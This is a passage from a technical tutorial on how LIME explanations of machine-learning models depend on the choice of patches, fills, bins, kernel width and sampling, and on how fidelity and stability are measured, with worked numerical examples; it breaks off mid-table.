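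Another choice is how to divide the image into patches. According to *LIMEcraft*, LIME's default algorithm works poorly on noise, partly hidden objects and patterns such as a zebra's stripes. *LIMEcraft* lets the user draw the patches by hand. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several algorithms on biological images and found that the default marked more irrelevant areas than the others. An algorithm that makes very small, even patches worked best for malaria, but according to the paper it would probably do worse where the relevant area is large and uneven. The paper recommends that experts in each field evaluate the options.

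The number of patches affects the weights as well. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derive a simple formula for the case where LIME weights all copies almost equally. The weight of patch $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{patch } j \text{ kept}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the copies, each of which keeps any given patch with probability one half. They apply it to a detector that outputs 1 only when every pixel of a certain shape is bright. Suppose the shape is spread over $p$ patches and the fill is black. The detector fires only if all $p$ patches survive, so its average output is $1/2^p$, rising to $1/2^{p-1}$ among copies that keep patch $j$. Twice the difference is $1/2^{p-1}$.

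If the shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1, but if it is spread over four, each gets 1/8, for a total of only 1/2. Garreau and Mardaoui found weights close to these predictions when they ran LIME with 1,000 copies on images of handwritten digits. An object can therefore rank lower merely because the algorithm cut it into more pieces.

### What stands in for an absent patch

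An image classifier cannot accept a picture with missing pixels, so LIME has to fill the gap. Ribeiro and colleagues describe greying patches out, but by default the software fills each patch with its own average colour. If the fill closely resembles the original patch, the model's output hardly changes when the patch is "absent", so by the formula above the patch's weight is close to zero even if the patch is important.

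In an example from Sokol and Flach, a classifier assigned a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. When they filled all but one of the patches with each patch's own average colour, the probability fell only to 77%. With black as the fill, it fell to 9%. The average colours had left the outlines of the patches visible, which was apparently enough for the classifier to recognise the dog. Under that fill, nearly the whole picture counted as absent but the prediction barely changed, so there was little real change to divide among the patches' weights.

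Covering patches of an image with black can also affect the model's prediction. Using a single colour hides the edges between neighbouring covered patches, but not those between covered and uncovered ones. The method assumes, too, that the model does not associate the colour with any class, which might well be false for a classifier trained on night scenes or X-rays.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight simple fills for covered patches on a photograph that a classifier had labelled "band-aid". The fills included black, the patch's average colour, the whole image's average colour, and several colours taken from neighbouring patches or the image's border. None of them made the band-aid the most important patch in the explanation. Sometimes the fill was too similar to the original, and sometimes the outline of the covered patch still revealed what was in it.

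Their alternative is inpainting, in which a second neural network fills the gap with plausible content. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Removing Input Features Using Generative Models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) had already combined inpainting with LIME, but that version also failed to rank the plaster first. Lindl and colleagues did find the plaster, using a newer inpainting network.

In a picture of rose hips, the patches did not quite cover the fruit, and the newer network used the slivers left at the edges to paint the fruit back in. An analyst would then have seen little change in the prediction and concluded that the fruit didn't matter. When Lindl and colleagues added an eight-pixel margin to each patch, the network painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

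They also measured how far the altered pictures departed from real ones, using a distance between the features that a classifier extracts from each set, where a lower score means more realistic pictures. The new method scored 6.7, average colours 30.5 and their reimplementation of the older inpainting method 56.5, so inpainting is not always more realistic than a flat colour. They also report that the new method gives better explanations, on a measure that rewards a small crop on which the classifier remains confident. This is useful evidence, but a confident prediction on a crop is only a proxy for a correct account of the original prediction.

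A realistic fill also changes what a patch's weight measures. When the plaster is replaced with black, its weight reflects the contrast between the plaster and a black shape. Inpainting replaces it with the bare skin that might have been there, so the weight is closer to what most people mean when they ask whether the plaster mattered.

### How bins can hide a variable

People often think about numbers in ranges, and "high sugar content" is easier to grasp than 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams. The Python version of LIME therefore divides each numeric column into four bins by default, each containing a quarter of the data. The R package *iml* doesn't do this. To make a copy, LIME picks a random bin for each column and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. In place of that value, the surrogate receives a one if the value is in the same bin as the case's, and a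 zero otherwise.

As Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) explain in *bLIMEy*, the weight on a bin from 2 to 7 measures the difference between values inside that range and values on either side of it, such as 1 and 8. If the model's output rises steadily with the variable, the values below the range and the values above it have opposite effects on the weight, and these effects can cancel.

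Garreau and von Luxburg worked out exactly when this happens for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a slope and adds up the results. With many copies, the weight of variable $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\,\bigl(m_{\text{case}} - \bar m_{\text{others}}\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the model's slope, $m_{\text{case}}$ is the average of the values drawn in the case's bin, and $\bar m_{\text{others}}$ is the mean of the corresponding averages for the other bins. It is reassuring that the weight is proportional to the slope. But the term in brackets can be zero, and then the slope makes no difference.

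Take an invented model that sets a flat's rent at €10 per square metre. The flats in the data are spread evenly between 20 and 120 square metres, and someone wants an explanation for a flat of 72. With five bins, the boundaries fall at 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the bin averages are 30, 50, 70, 90 and 110. The flat is in the middle bin, so the weight is

$$10 \times \left(70 - \frac{30 + 50 + 90 + 110}{4}\right) = 10 \times (70 - 70) = 0$$

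Floor area is the only thing that determines the rent, and the explanation gives it no weight at all. With four bins, a boundary falls at 70 and the averages are 32.5, 57.5, 82.5 and 107.5. The flat of 72 square metres is now in the third bin:

$$10 \times \left(82.5 - \frac{32.5 + 57.5 + 107.5}{3}\right) \approx 167$$

A slightly smaller flat, of 68 square metres, gets a very different explanation.

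| Floor area | Rent | Weight with four bins | Weight with five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 m² | €680 | −167 | 0 |
| 72 m² | €720 | +167 | 0 |

These numbers are all calculated correctly. Flats of 60 to 80 square metres do cost the same, on average, as flats outside that range. But a tenant who sees a zero will wrongly conclude that floor area doesn't matter.

Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect with a linear model of ten variables. They spread each variable evenly from −10 to 10 and used 5,000 copies per explanation and 100 repetitions. Changing from four bins to five brought all ten weights close to zero.

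The default of four bins avoids exact cancellation when the data are evenly spread, but many real variables are unevenly spread. Suppose the average incomes in the four bins are 10, 20, 30 and 60 thousand euros. The mean of the other three bins is then the same as the third bin's average, 30, so an explanation of a linear model would give income a weight of zero for anyone in the third bin, whatever the model's slope.

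Even when nothing cancels, the sizes of the weights are hard to compare. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) used a simplified version of LIME to explain the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, in which both variables matter equally. The two variables got weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying too heavily on the size of a weight.

Sokol and Flach attribute part of the problem to bin boundaries, such as quartiles, that follow the distribution of the data instead of changes in the model's predictions. They propose choosing boundaries that make the model's predictions within each bin as uniform as possible. Even with good boundaries, the surrogate loses information if it merges every bin except the one containing the case into a single "absent" value. Suppose the model refuses applicants in the bin to the left of the case and accepts those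 in the two bins to the right. A linear surrogate on ones and zeros cannot represent that difference, because all three bins are coded as zero. Sokol and Flach therefore recommend a decision tree as the surrogate for tabular data, because it finds its own boundaries and can keep several of them.

### Checking the choice of features

Before fitting the surrogate to an image, the analyst can quickly test the fill by covering every patch and querying the model. If the model stays confident, as it did with the Eskimo dog, the fill is not removing the information and the weights will mean little. The analyst can then repeat the explanation with black, another colour and an inpainted fill. If a patch's weight depends heavily on the fill, it helps to look at the altered pictures to see what the model received. Agreement between fills is limited evidence that the weights are right, since all eight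 simple fills failed to put the plaster first.

For tabular data, the analyst can rerun the explanation with more bins or shifted boundaries. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest narrower bins, or none, when the exact value matters. But Sokol and colleagues warn that the bins help keep the explanation local, and that without them LIME depends only on its sampling and distance weights.

The most direct check is to change the suspected feature in the model's own input, leave everything else as it was, and query the model directly. Reducing the flat from 72 to 62 square metres lowers the predicted rent by €100, which shows that the surrogate's zero is misleading. With images, the analyst can remove the sepia tint from the whole photograph, or recolour a car to test whether its colour matters. *LIMEcraft* recommends inspecting image features this way, partly because it can help to uncover bias based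 on skin colour.

If a model has an input for race, changing only that input shows whether the model uses it directly for that person. If it has no such input, the analyst can only vary inputs that might stand in for race, such as criminal history, and compare the model's outputs for real people from different groups. Someone who has only a proprietary model's past scores can compare groups but cannot vary the inputs, and fitting a surrogate to those scores is no substitute for testing the model itself.

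## Setting the neighbourhood and measuring local fidelity

After an analyst has chosen the features, the explanation still depends on which altered copies the surrogate is fitted to and how much weight each copy gets. Most people leave both at the software's defaults. Changing either one can turn a reason for a prediction into a reason against it, and the usual local fidelity score does not always show this.

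### How local the default kernel is

The kernel width σ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. For tables, the Python software sets it to $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of columns. The square root makes sense because distances between rows tend to grow with $\sqrt{d}$, and a fixed width would therefore give almost every copy in a wide table a weight near zero. The 0.75 is harder to justify. In *Local Surrogate (LIME)*, Molnar asks where it comes from and says there is no good way to find the best width.

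With the default bins, the weights are easy to calculate. As Garreau and von Luxburg set out, the squared distance is just the number of columns, $m$, in which the copy has left the case's bin. The software also puts a 2 in front of σ², so the weight is

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{1.125\,d}\right)$$

The table shows the result for the default and for a width one third as large.

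| Share of columns outside the case's bin | Weight at $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | Weight at $0.25\sqrt{d}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A quarter | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Half | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Three quarters | 0.51 | 0.002 |
| All | 0.41 | 0.0003 |

At the default width, a copy that differs from the case in every column still has 41% of the weight of a copy that differs in none. This holds for any table, because the weight depends only on the share of columns that differ. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) consider the default width too large to be truly local, because it is above 1 for any table with two or more columns. Molnar's introductory picture of LIME for tables uses a multiplier of 0.15 instead of the default 0.75.

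However, narrowing the kernel can make the explanation depend on very few copies, because it changes the weights without creating new copies. In a table with ten columns and four bins each, a random copy stays in the case's bin in eight or more columns about once in 2,400 draws, so a set of 5,000 copies would include about two of these.

### Where the copies lie

If the analyst switches the bins off, LIME's copies cluster around the average row of the table. One advantage is that the sampler needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each column, so it can roughly approximate the training data even when the analyst doesn't have that data, which is often the case.

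The clustering does little harm when the case is close to average. But suppose a case lies two standard deviations above the mean in five columns. In each column, about 16% of the draws fall within one standard deviation of the case. Only about one copy in 10,000 does so in all five, so a typical run may not contain any copy that resembles the case. The default bins avoid crowding at the centre because LIME picks each bin equally often, but the sampling still ignores where the case is.

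Both versions also draw every column separately. Preserving the correlations would require the original data and a model of how the columns vary together. Separate draws keep a surrogate from attributing influence to a feature that the model doesn't use, but they can also produce a 19-year-old who has worked for 30 years. The black-box model's training data included no one like that, so its prediction for such a copy is unreliable, yet the surrogate is still fitted to it. Under the default kernel, these copies can count nearly as much as realistic ones.

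The distance measure is also questionable. Molnar doubts that a unit of one feature is equivalent to a unit of another, and expects the problem to grow with the number of features. Gruber and Kopper call settings such as the neighbourhood and the sampling strategy arbitrary, and warn that an explanation that depends heavily on them can hardly be trusted.

### A reason that changes sign

Molnar shows how much the width can matter with a model that has only one input:

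$$y = \begin{cases} (x+2)^2 & \text{if } x \le 1 \\ 10 - x - 0.05x^2 & \text{if } x > 1 \end{cases}$$

The prediction rises steeply until $x = 1$ and then falls gently. The case to explain is $x = 1.6$, just past the peak, where the model predicts 8.27. Molnar drew 200 random values of $x$ and fitted a straight line at each of three kernel widths, 0.1, 0.75 and 2. Depending on the width, $x$ seemed to have a negative effect, a positive effect or none.

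A reader can reproduce this by hand with a few equally weighted points. Each row below uses points spaced evenly around the case, and the last column gives the slope of the straight line that best fits them.

| Values of $x$ | Predictions | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | 8.50, 8.27, 8.04 | −1.16 |
| 0.5, 1.05, 1.6, 2.15, 2.7 | 6.25, 8.89, 8.27, 7.62, 6.94 | +0.02 |
| −1.4, 0.1, 1.6, 3.1, 4.6 | 0.36, 4.41, 8.27, 6.42, 4.34 | +0.66 |

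The narrow neighbourhood contains only the gentle decline, and the slope fitted there equals the model's exact slope at 1.6. The widest one includes the steep climb on the left, which outweighs the decline on the right. At an intermediate width, the two nearly cancel, and a reader would conclude that the model's only input makes no difference.

The right width depends on which comparison the reader has in mind. The slope of −1.16 describes what a small increase in $x$ would do. A positive slope better explains why this prediction is so much higher than the 4 that the model gives at $x = 0$, the centre of Molnar's data, since moving up from 0 raised the prediction. An analyst should repeat the explanation at several widths and tell the reader if a weight changes sign, rather than report only the sign at the default width.

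### When the weights follow the model's slope

A model's *gradient* at a given point is the list of its slopes there, one for each input. For a linear model, LIME multiplies each slope by a factor that can be zero or negative, as in the rent example. Garreau and von Luxburg show in *Explaining the Explainer* how this factor depends on the kernel width.

Their proof uses a simplified version of LIME, which keeps the bins but weights each copy by its actual distance from the case. Let $a_j$ be the model's slope for input $j$. Their result then amounts to

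$$\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(\text{average inside the case's bin} - \text{average outside it}\bigr)$$

where both averages of the input count each copy by its kernel weight. If the input has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the case has the value $x$, the weighted copies centre on

$$\tilde\mu = \frac{\sigma^2\mu + s^2x}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

A narrow kernel puts this centre close to the case, and a wide one puts it close to the mean of the data. The weight $\beta_j$ is zero when the centre is at the midpoint of the case's bin, because the copies on either side balance.

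In an invented example, an input has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, a slope of 10, and quartiles at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. A case at 0.6 is therefore in the bin from 0 to 0.67.

| Kernel width | Average inside the bin | Average outside it | LIME's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.61 | −2.5 |
| 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.04 | +2.9 |

The model is a straight line with a positive slope, yet the narrowest kernel gives a negative weight. The case is close to the upper edge of its bin, so most of the copies outside the bin that count are just above it, where predictions are higher. The narrow kernel gave the right sign in Molnar's example but the wrong one here, so "narrower is better" is not a safe rule for a surrogate that uses bins.

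In the default software, a copy's weight depends only on how many of its columns fall outside the case's bins. For a linear model, the width then drops out of the formula, leaving the difference between bin averages, which can hide a variable altogether. Width still matters for models whose inputs interact. If it is very small, only copies that share all the case's bins count, and because the surrogate's inputs are the same for all of them, it can fit only a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg add that LIME's default penalty on large weights makes important features even more likely to disappear. They also prove that the surrogate's error generally stays above zero even when the model is linear, because a surrogate that uses only bins as inputs cannot reproduce a slope within a bin.

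According to work by Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Garreau and von Luxburg, LIME comes closer to the gradient when it doesn't sort feature values into bins. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that the weights are meaningful when the model is linear or a simple decision tree. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui show that if the model is smooth, a patch's weight is close to the sum of its *integrated gradients*. These average the gradient along a path from a reference image to the original, so the weight describes the model's behaviour along the whole path, not just near the original.

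### What R² can and cannot establish

The usual measure of local fidelity is a weighted R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

The numerator is LIME's own loss, and the denominator is the loss from predicting the weighted average $\bar f$ for every copy. An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces all the model's predictions, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than a constant. The R package displays a score from 0 to 1, labelled "Explanation Fit", beside each explanation.

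A low R² is a useful warning. In Molnar's example, R² is above 0.99 for the narrowest of the three sets of points, about 0 for the middle one and 0.29 for the widest. An analyst who saw 0.29 would know that a straight line does not describe the model well over that range.

A high R² is less conclusive, because LIME calculates it on the same copies it used to fit the surrogate. If all the copies in Molnar's example had landed near the centre of the data, at −1, 0 and 1, where the model predicts 1, 4 and 9, the best line through them would have a slope of +4 and an R² of 0.98. That line would fit the model well near the centre, but the model's slope at the case being explained is −1.16.

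Comparing the two models' predictions for the case would reveal this mistake, since the line predicts 11.07 at $x = 1.6$ and the model predicts 8.27. The comparison needs no extra queries, and it would also reveal the gap that White and d'Avila Garcez found in LIME's explanations of credit decisions. A second test is to draw new copies close to the case and calculate the error on them.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested fidelity differently, by explaining models whose important features they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews, and limited each model to at most ten features for any review. LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those features. This *recall* test does not depend on the surrogate's own copies. But it counts a feature as found even when the size or sign of its weight is wrong, and large neural networks do not rely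 on just ten words. Garreau and von Luxburg defend tests on simple models by arguing that a method that fails on a linear model cannot be trusted with a deep network. Passing such a test is therefore a minimum requirement, and does not show how well LIME explains the models people need it for.

### Drawing copies closer to the case

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) attribute much of LIME's poor fidelity on images to a narrow kernel combined with distant copies. They measure squared distance as the number of missing patches, so at the default image width of 0.25, a copy missing only one patch has a weight of $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth. LIME removes each patch with probability one half, so only about one copy in 50,000 keeps at least 19 patches out of 20. Almost all the copies therefore have negligible weights, and the penalty on large coefficients pushes the whole explanation towards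 zero. In tests on 100 photographs with 2,048 copies each, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

One version of GLIME samples the copies that LIME would weight heavily more often, then counts all copies equally. With unlimited copies, its explanation would be the same as LIME's, but GLIME needs far fewer copies to converge, which also makes repeated runs agree better. A badly chosen width is still a problem, however. In Tan and colleagues' formula, each patch is kept with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. With 20 patches, about 30% of copies lose at least one patch at a width of 0.5, but only about two in a million do at 0.25.

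Another version adds random noise to the original instead of replacing patches with a fill. It can sample in every direction around the case, whereas all of LIME's copies lie between the original and the filled-in picture. To measure fidelity, Tan and colleagues choose a radius, draw points within that distance of the case and convert the mean squared error at those points into a score with a maximum of 1. This score is more informative than R² on LIME's own copies because it measures fidelity in a neighbourhood the analyst has chosen explicitly. Fidelity tended to peak at a radius larger than the standard deviation of the noise, so an analyst who cares about a particular radius has to tune the noise for it.

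Adding slight noise to a patch also tests something different from removing the object in it, and a person who asks whether the object mattered usually wants to know the effect of removing it. Tan and colleagues also had ten participants in each test rate the explanations from 1 to 5. GLIME averaged 3.37 against LIME's 2.96 when the classifier was right, and 3.42 against 2.33 when it was wrong. These ratings measure how intuitive or helpful people found the explanations, not whether the explanations were faithful.

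Shrestha and colleagues' method for tabular data, HF-LIME, draws altered copies of the case from inside a ball around it. It chooses a random direction and then a distance, with distances that follow the kernel. It also replaces LIME's linear surrogate with one made of connected straight pieces, whose slope can change at certain values of a feature. LEMON, an earlier method by Collaris and colleagues, uses the same ball but keeps a linear surrogate, so comparing LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME shows how much each change contributes.

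Shrestha and colleagues ran this comparison on five data sets with three kinds of black-box model and six kernel widths. After fitting each surrogate, they drew 50,000 new copies from the ball and calculated the root mean squared error, roughly the typical gap between the surrogate's prediction and the model's. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's on average. HF-LIME's was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from moving the copies, and the rest from a more flexible surrogate.

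Testing on new copies is stricter than computing R² on the old ones, but the new copies come from the same ball that LEMON and HF-LIME used for fitting and LIME did not. This difference can greatly increase LIME's error. On the breast cancer data at the default width, LIME's error in predicting a neural network's probabilities was 0.985, whereas a surrogate that always answered 0.5 could never be wrong by more than 0.5. LIME's explanation was clearly useless inside that ball, which is a fair criticism if the ball is what the reader means by "near". The result doesn't show how well LIME fitted its own, more scattered copies. LEMON also had a lower error than HF-LIME in that setting (0.228 against 0.287), although the paper claims the lowest error for HF-LIME in every setting.

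### Using a more flexible surrogate

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, focus on the surrogate. They first fit an ordinary decision tree to the copies. They then rewrite the tree as a small neural network in which each yes-or-no question becomes gradual, so that a value just above a threshold is treated nearly the same as one just below it. Finally, they adjust the thresholds and predictions to reduce the weighted error. The black-box model in their main experiments was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives the average R² for each surrogate.

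| Data set | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris (flowers) | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits (handwriting) | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype (forests) | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

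The neural tree had the highest R² on seven of the eight data sets. On the California data, though, the ordinary tree achieved most of the improvement and is easier to read. On the Ames data the linear surrogate was clearly the best, perhaps because the network was nearly linear around those cases and a tree has to approximate a slope with a series of steps. An analyst can fit both a line and a tree to the same copies without querying the black-box model again, so there is little reason to choose one beforehand.

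This R² weights all copies equally, even though the fitting gave more weight to those near the case. It therefore measures how well the surrogate matches the model across the whole sampled region, and it can be high even when the match near the case is poor. Flexible surrogates also need testing on copies they were not fitted to, because they can partly memorise the copies used for fitting. They also lose some readability. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that a person can still trace a path from the root of the tree to a leaf, but when the questions are gradual, several leaves can contribute to one prediction.

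### Measures that remove features

The scores above compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's. Other measures check the explanation by removing features from the case and querying the model again, and they can contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them:

- *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between the change in the output that the weights predict and the change that actually happens. Lower is better.
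- *Sufficiency* is how far the output falls when only the features named in the explanation remain. Lower is better, because it means that those features support the prediction by themselves.
- *Comprehensiveness* is how far the output falls when those features are removed. Higher is better, because it means that the prediction depended on them.

Of the three, infidelity is the closest to LIME's own loss, but it depends on which changes the analyst tests.

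Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features that gives the case a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, called A, B and C here, and measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the two features with the largest weights in each.

| Explanation | Weights | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
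|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one measure. A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features, 1 and 2, contribute little without the others, and keeping only those two leaves a score of 1 out of 20. Keeping only B's top two leaves 7, so sufficiency ranks B above A, even though infidelity ranks A far above B. Removing C's top two leaves 1, so comprehensiveness ranks C above both. The rankings conflict because the features work in combination and each measure tests different combinations. The differences are not random error, since every number here is exact.

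Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Someone still has to decide which changes to compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results, and justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. Their worked example is the notices that United States lenders send to refused applicants. On this view, the infidelity measure suits an applicant who plans to change one thing at a time, provided the test uses changes she could make. A moderator who wants to know whether two words are enough to get a comment blocked needs sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is more useful to a developer who suspects that a model could not make a prediction without a certain feature.

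A measure can also mislead because people read it backwards. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited explanations of models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. They had 253 records with 83 features each, and audited 30 test cases. Their fidelity score replaces the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest with their averages:

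$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x \text{ without its top } k \text{ features})|}{|f(x)|}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If the prediction doesn't change, the fraction is zero and the score is 1. A score near 1 therefore means that the top features hardly mattered, but the paper interprets it as evidence that they mattered.

The mistake affects the conclusions. For the paper's neural network, replacing LIME's top three features gave a score of 0.984, so the prediction moved by only 1.6% on average. Replacing SHAP's top three moved it by about 16%. The paper describes LIME's three features as genuinely important to the network, but by its own formula, SHAP's three mattered about ten times as much. The audit then averages fidelity with a measure of robustness to produce a "Trust Score", on which LIME gets 0.812 and SHAP 0.729.

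The paper's fidelity score for XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, stayed at about 0.62 whether the audit replaced 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 of the 83 features, and was almost identical for LIME and SHAP. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to an overconfident model, and say that the score no longer distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. That may be true, but a more favourable reading is also possible. Under the score's formula, replacing three features moved the prediction by about 38% and replacing 79 more moved it no further, as one would expect if the model relied on very few features and both methods had found them.

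Replacing three randomly chosen features would help decide between these interpretations. If the prediction again moved by 38%, the score would be uninformative for this model. If it barely moved, LIME and SHAP would have identified the features that mattered. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues that similarly compares fidelity measures by counting how often each one rates a faithful explanation as better than a random one. An analyst can run the same check on any score before relying on it, which would also show whether they are reading the score the wrong way round.

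## Testing whether the explanation is stable

Even after choosing the features and the neighbourhood, an analyst can run LIME twice on the same case and get different explanations. *Stability* is the degree to which explanations agree when someone repeats the procedure or changes the case slightly. Knab and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover differences that come from the case, the random sampling or the black-box model. They warn that a person who receives conflicting explanations may not know which of these caused the conflict. An analyst can find the cause by changing one thing at a time.

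| What changes | What stays the same | What a different explanation may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The random copies | Case, model and method | There are too few copies, or two features are nearly tied |
| The case, slightly | Model and method | The explanation is noisy, or the model behaves differently there |
| The model, for one equally accurate | Case and method | The two models rely on different features |
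| The explanation method | Case and model | The methods measure different things, or one of them is wrong |

### Measuring agreement

Suppose an analyst explains a refused loan twice, keeping five features each time. Both lists include income, debt ratio and missed payments. The first also has loan size and age of the oldest account, while the second has savings and length of employment. The lists share three of their five features, an overlap of 0.60. Most of the research instead uses the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. Here that is 3/7, or 0.43. If two five-feature lists are identical, replacing one feature in one of them lowers the index from 1 to 4/6, or 0.67.

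The Jaccard index ignores the order of the features. *Kendall's W* measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. With $m$ runs that each rank $k$ features,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(k^3 - k)}$$

To get $S$, the analyst adds up each feature's ranks, subtracts the average total from each total, and sums the squared differences. If three runs rank three features 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 1-2-3, the totals are 3, 7 and 8. Their average is 6, so $S$ is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 and $W$ is 0.78. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) points out that $W$ cannot distinguish explanations that rank the features identically but give them different weights.

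*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) uses two indices that Visani had helped to develop, each ranging from 0 to 1. The Variables Stability Index measures whether repeated runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a feature's weight stays statistically the same across those runs. An analyst needs both because the selected features can stay the same while their weights vary widely.

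Scores called "stability" may come from different tests. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) tests LIME by explaining one case ten times with different random copies and measuring how far the weights differ from their average. For SHAP, it alters the case slightly and explains it again. Its SHAP score of 0.998 on a model that detects faults in power systems therefore cannot be compared with a LIME score from repeated runs.

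### The same case with new random copies

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest of 500 trees to tell malignant breast tumours from benign ones using 30 measurements. It classified about 95% of new cases correctly. They then picked one case at random and ran LIME on it 100 times. Each run used 1,000 new copies of the case and selected five features. LIME selected only three features consistently. The other places varied a good deal, and even the top three features changed order.

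In another 20 runs, the same two features always took the first two places, but their order varied. The top feature was the same in 61% of all pairs of runs, which means that one feature came first in 15 runs and the other in 5. Anyone who asked only for the most important reason would have received the less common answer a quarter of the time.

The variation starts with the random copies. Each run estimates a feature's importance from a different sample, so the estimates differ a little. Halving this error requires four times as many copies.

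LIME selects features with lasso, which can produce a different list when the estimates change only slightly. Lasso starts with the feature that correlates most strongly with the model's predictions, then adds whichever feature correlates most with what the surrogate has not yet explained. When two features are nearly tied, sampling error determines which one enters first. In the early steps, the unexplained part also contains the effects of all the features not yet added, and an irrelevant feature can correlate with that mixture by chance and be selected.

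Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a very simple model:

$$f = x_1 + 0.75\,x_2 + 0.7\,x_3$$

A linear surrogate can reproduce this model perfectly, and the three inputs are independent. Yet with 1,000 samples, Lasso selected $x_3$ before $x_2$ in about 20% of runs. An analyst who kept two features would have reported a different pair in those runs. Reporting that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are almost equally important would be more informative than reporting only whichever was selected first.

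### Why a fixed seed is not enough

Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*. If the analyst fixes the seed, LIME draws the same copies and gives the same explanation every time. This is useful for record-keeping, because a colleague can reproduce the result exactly, but the result still depends on one arbitrary sample. In the breast cancer example, about a quarter of seeds would give a different top feature from the rest.

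Fixing the seed also hides disagreement between runs, which would warn the analyst that the explanation is unstable. Someone with an interest in the outcome could even try several seeds and keep one whose explanation leaves out an awkward feature. An analyst who wants a reproducible record should therefore test several seeds before fixing one, and report how much the explanations differed.

### Taking enough copies

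The obvious remedy is to take more copies, but the number needed depends on how close the competing features are. S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, works this out during the run. Before adding a feature, it compares the two strongest candidates and accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the two candidates' estimated correlations with the unexplained part of the predictions, and $n$ is the number of copies. The variance $s^2$ measures how much the difference between the candidates varies from copy to copy. The value of $Z_\alpha$ depends on the confidence level the analyst chooses, and is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The 2 is there because the present run and a future repetition both have sampling error.

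Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.02, $s$ is 0.5 and there are 1,000 copies. The lead would have to exceed

$$1.645 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{1000}} = 0.037$$

so it is too small. The required lead shrinks with the square root of $n$, which means that S-LIME needs about $1000 \times (0.037/0.02)^2$, or roughly 3,400 copies. It draws a new set of that size and starts again. If two features are exactly tied, no number of copies will separate them, so the analyst also sets a maximum.

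The confidence level applies to each choice separately. If five independent choices each pass with exactly 95% confidence, a repetition would make all five again only about 77% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times on each test case. The table shows the average Jaccard index for lists of five features.

| Model and test cases | LIME | S-LIME |
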